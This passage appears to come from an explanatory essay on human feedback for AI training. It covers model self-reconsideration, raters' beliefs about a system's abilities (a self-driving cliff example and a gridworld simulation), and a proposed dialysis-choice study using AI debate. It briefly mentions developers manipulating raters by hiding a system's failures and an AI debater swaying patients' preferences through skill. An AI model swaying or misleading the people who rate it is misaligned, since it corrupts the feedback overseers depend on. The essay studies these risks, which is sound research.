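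People, like the models, had no new facts, so a lack of information can't fully explain the difference between them. Perhaps people noticed things they had missed, or got better at the task with practice. In a control condition, the models answered again without seeing their first answer, but the reported tests of that comparison don't include people. This makes it hard to tell how much of the human gain came from reconsidering an answer and how much from doing the task twice.

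Another reason for caution is that only about 10 to 15 crowdworkers took part in each task. The instructions also asked the AI to agree or disagree with an earlier answer, which may have led it to change good ones. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the film ratings still got worse, but by less.

Asking a model to "think again" may therefore not simulate human reflection. If a model first predicts that a rater would choose the clinic, then predicts home after five rounds of reconsideration, the change may reflect only the direction in which the model tends to drift. The predictions would be evidence about the rater only if they matched what real people conclude after reconsidering. Hindsight simulation is somewhat more promising because it adds information about consequences. These experiments also tested reconsideration of a finished answer,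 so they don't show whether a model benefits from reasoning for longer before its first answer.

### Rating for the system one will get

A perfectly informed rater could still give bad training signals if she misjudges what the trained system will be able to do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a self-driving car that can reach its destination by a quick road along a cliff or a safer detour inland. A rater who knows that a perfect driver would take the cliff road may prefer a clip of the car doing so. The car then learns to take that road, and may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

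For a fixed set of comparisons, they define the rater's ideal beliefs as the ones whose resulting choices would produce the best trained system. With limited data or a limited system, those need not be beliefs about perfect behaviour. Under some simplifying assumptions, including noiseless preferences and a system that obeys all of them, they prove that

performance with her beliefs ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

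Here δ is how far her estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal estimate, and γ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the loss can't exceed 5. The actual loss may be smaller, and it is zero if the error doesn't change any of her choices.

They also ran a simulation in which an agent crosses a small grid with cliffs and sometimes moves at random. The table compares simulated raters who assume the agent never moves at random with simulated raters who know how often it does. Higher scores are better.

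| Share of random moves | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater assumes no random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| Rater assumes the true share | 7.92 | 1.47 | −3.70 | −7.36 |

When the agent often moved at random, it did better if its raters knew its limits, because agents trained by raters who assumed perfection learned to walk too close to the cliff. But when only 10% of moves were random, agents trained by the accurate raters did worse, and by a larger margin than they had gained in either of the cases with more random moves. The simulation therefore supports the claim that raters who assume perfection are sometimes worse teachers, but not that an accurate view of the agent is always best.

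Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about how well a car drives affect which journeys they prefer. They showed some participants a video of a car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal journeys, each with one faster and one more cautious option. People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than people who had seen good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only answers they gave with extreme confidence, so the effect could differ among ordinary raters.

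A developer could misuse a video that shifts raters' choices. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration, which shows raters a representative sample of what the system does, from manipulation, which might hide its failures. They suggest updating raters as training proceeds, since the system may become more competent.

Railton required an adviser to take Lonnie's tastes and abilities as they are. A rater should also consider the AI system's abilities, because the answer she would want from a perfect assistant may not be the one to prefer from a system that makes mistakes. A kidney specialist might think the ideal answer tells a patient exactly how to adjust treatment after a weekend of salty food. But if the trained system will sometimes get the numbers wrong, the specialist should prefer an answer that sends the patient to the kidney team.

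### Questions without an answer key

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise tell whether a judge had improved. A claim about masks is true or false, and the delivery game has a fixed score. There is no known answer to whether a patient should give up the company at the clinic for free afternoons at home. If a debate changes her preference, the change alone doesn't show whether she learned something or was swayed by the debater's skill.

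The film ratings come closest to a question of value, but the correct answer is still the number of stars the reviewer chose. The task tests whether people can work out someone else's verdict, which is useful for a rater who has to judge by a patient's concerns. It doesn't test whether the reviewer was right about the film, or what she would think after watching it again.

A better test would use a real choice that mixes facts with values. Researchers could recruit people who will soon have to choose between home and clinic dialysis, and randomly assign each person to get a leaflet, a debate between two AI systems, an extra week to think or no help. Everyone would answer factual questions, such as how long training for home dialysis takes, and state a preference. The factual answers would show whether the help had informed people.

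The researchers could test whether the debate had also swayed people's choices by randomly deciding which side gets the more capable debater. Suppose 70% of people choose home dialysis when the better debater argues for it, but only 45% do when that debater argues for the clinic. That 25-point difference comes from the debater's skill. If it stayed large even among people who got all the facts right, the debate would be a poor way to find out what patients want.

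The researchers could then ask volunteers for whom both treatments were medically suitable to spend a few months on each, in random order, before choosing again. The most useful kind of help would be the one after which people's early preferences best matched these later choices. Randomising the order would also let the researchers check whether most people chose whichever treatment they had tried last, in which case the later choices would not be a good standard for judging the early preferences.
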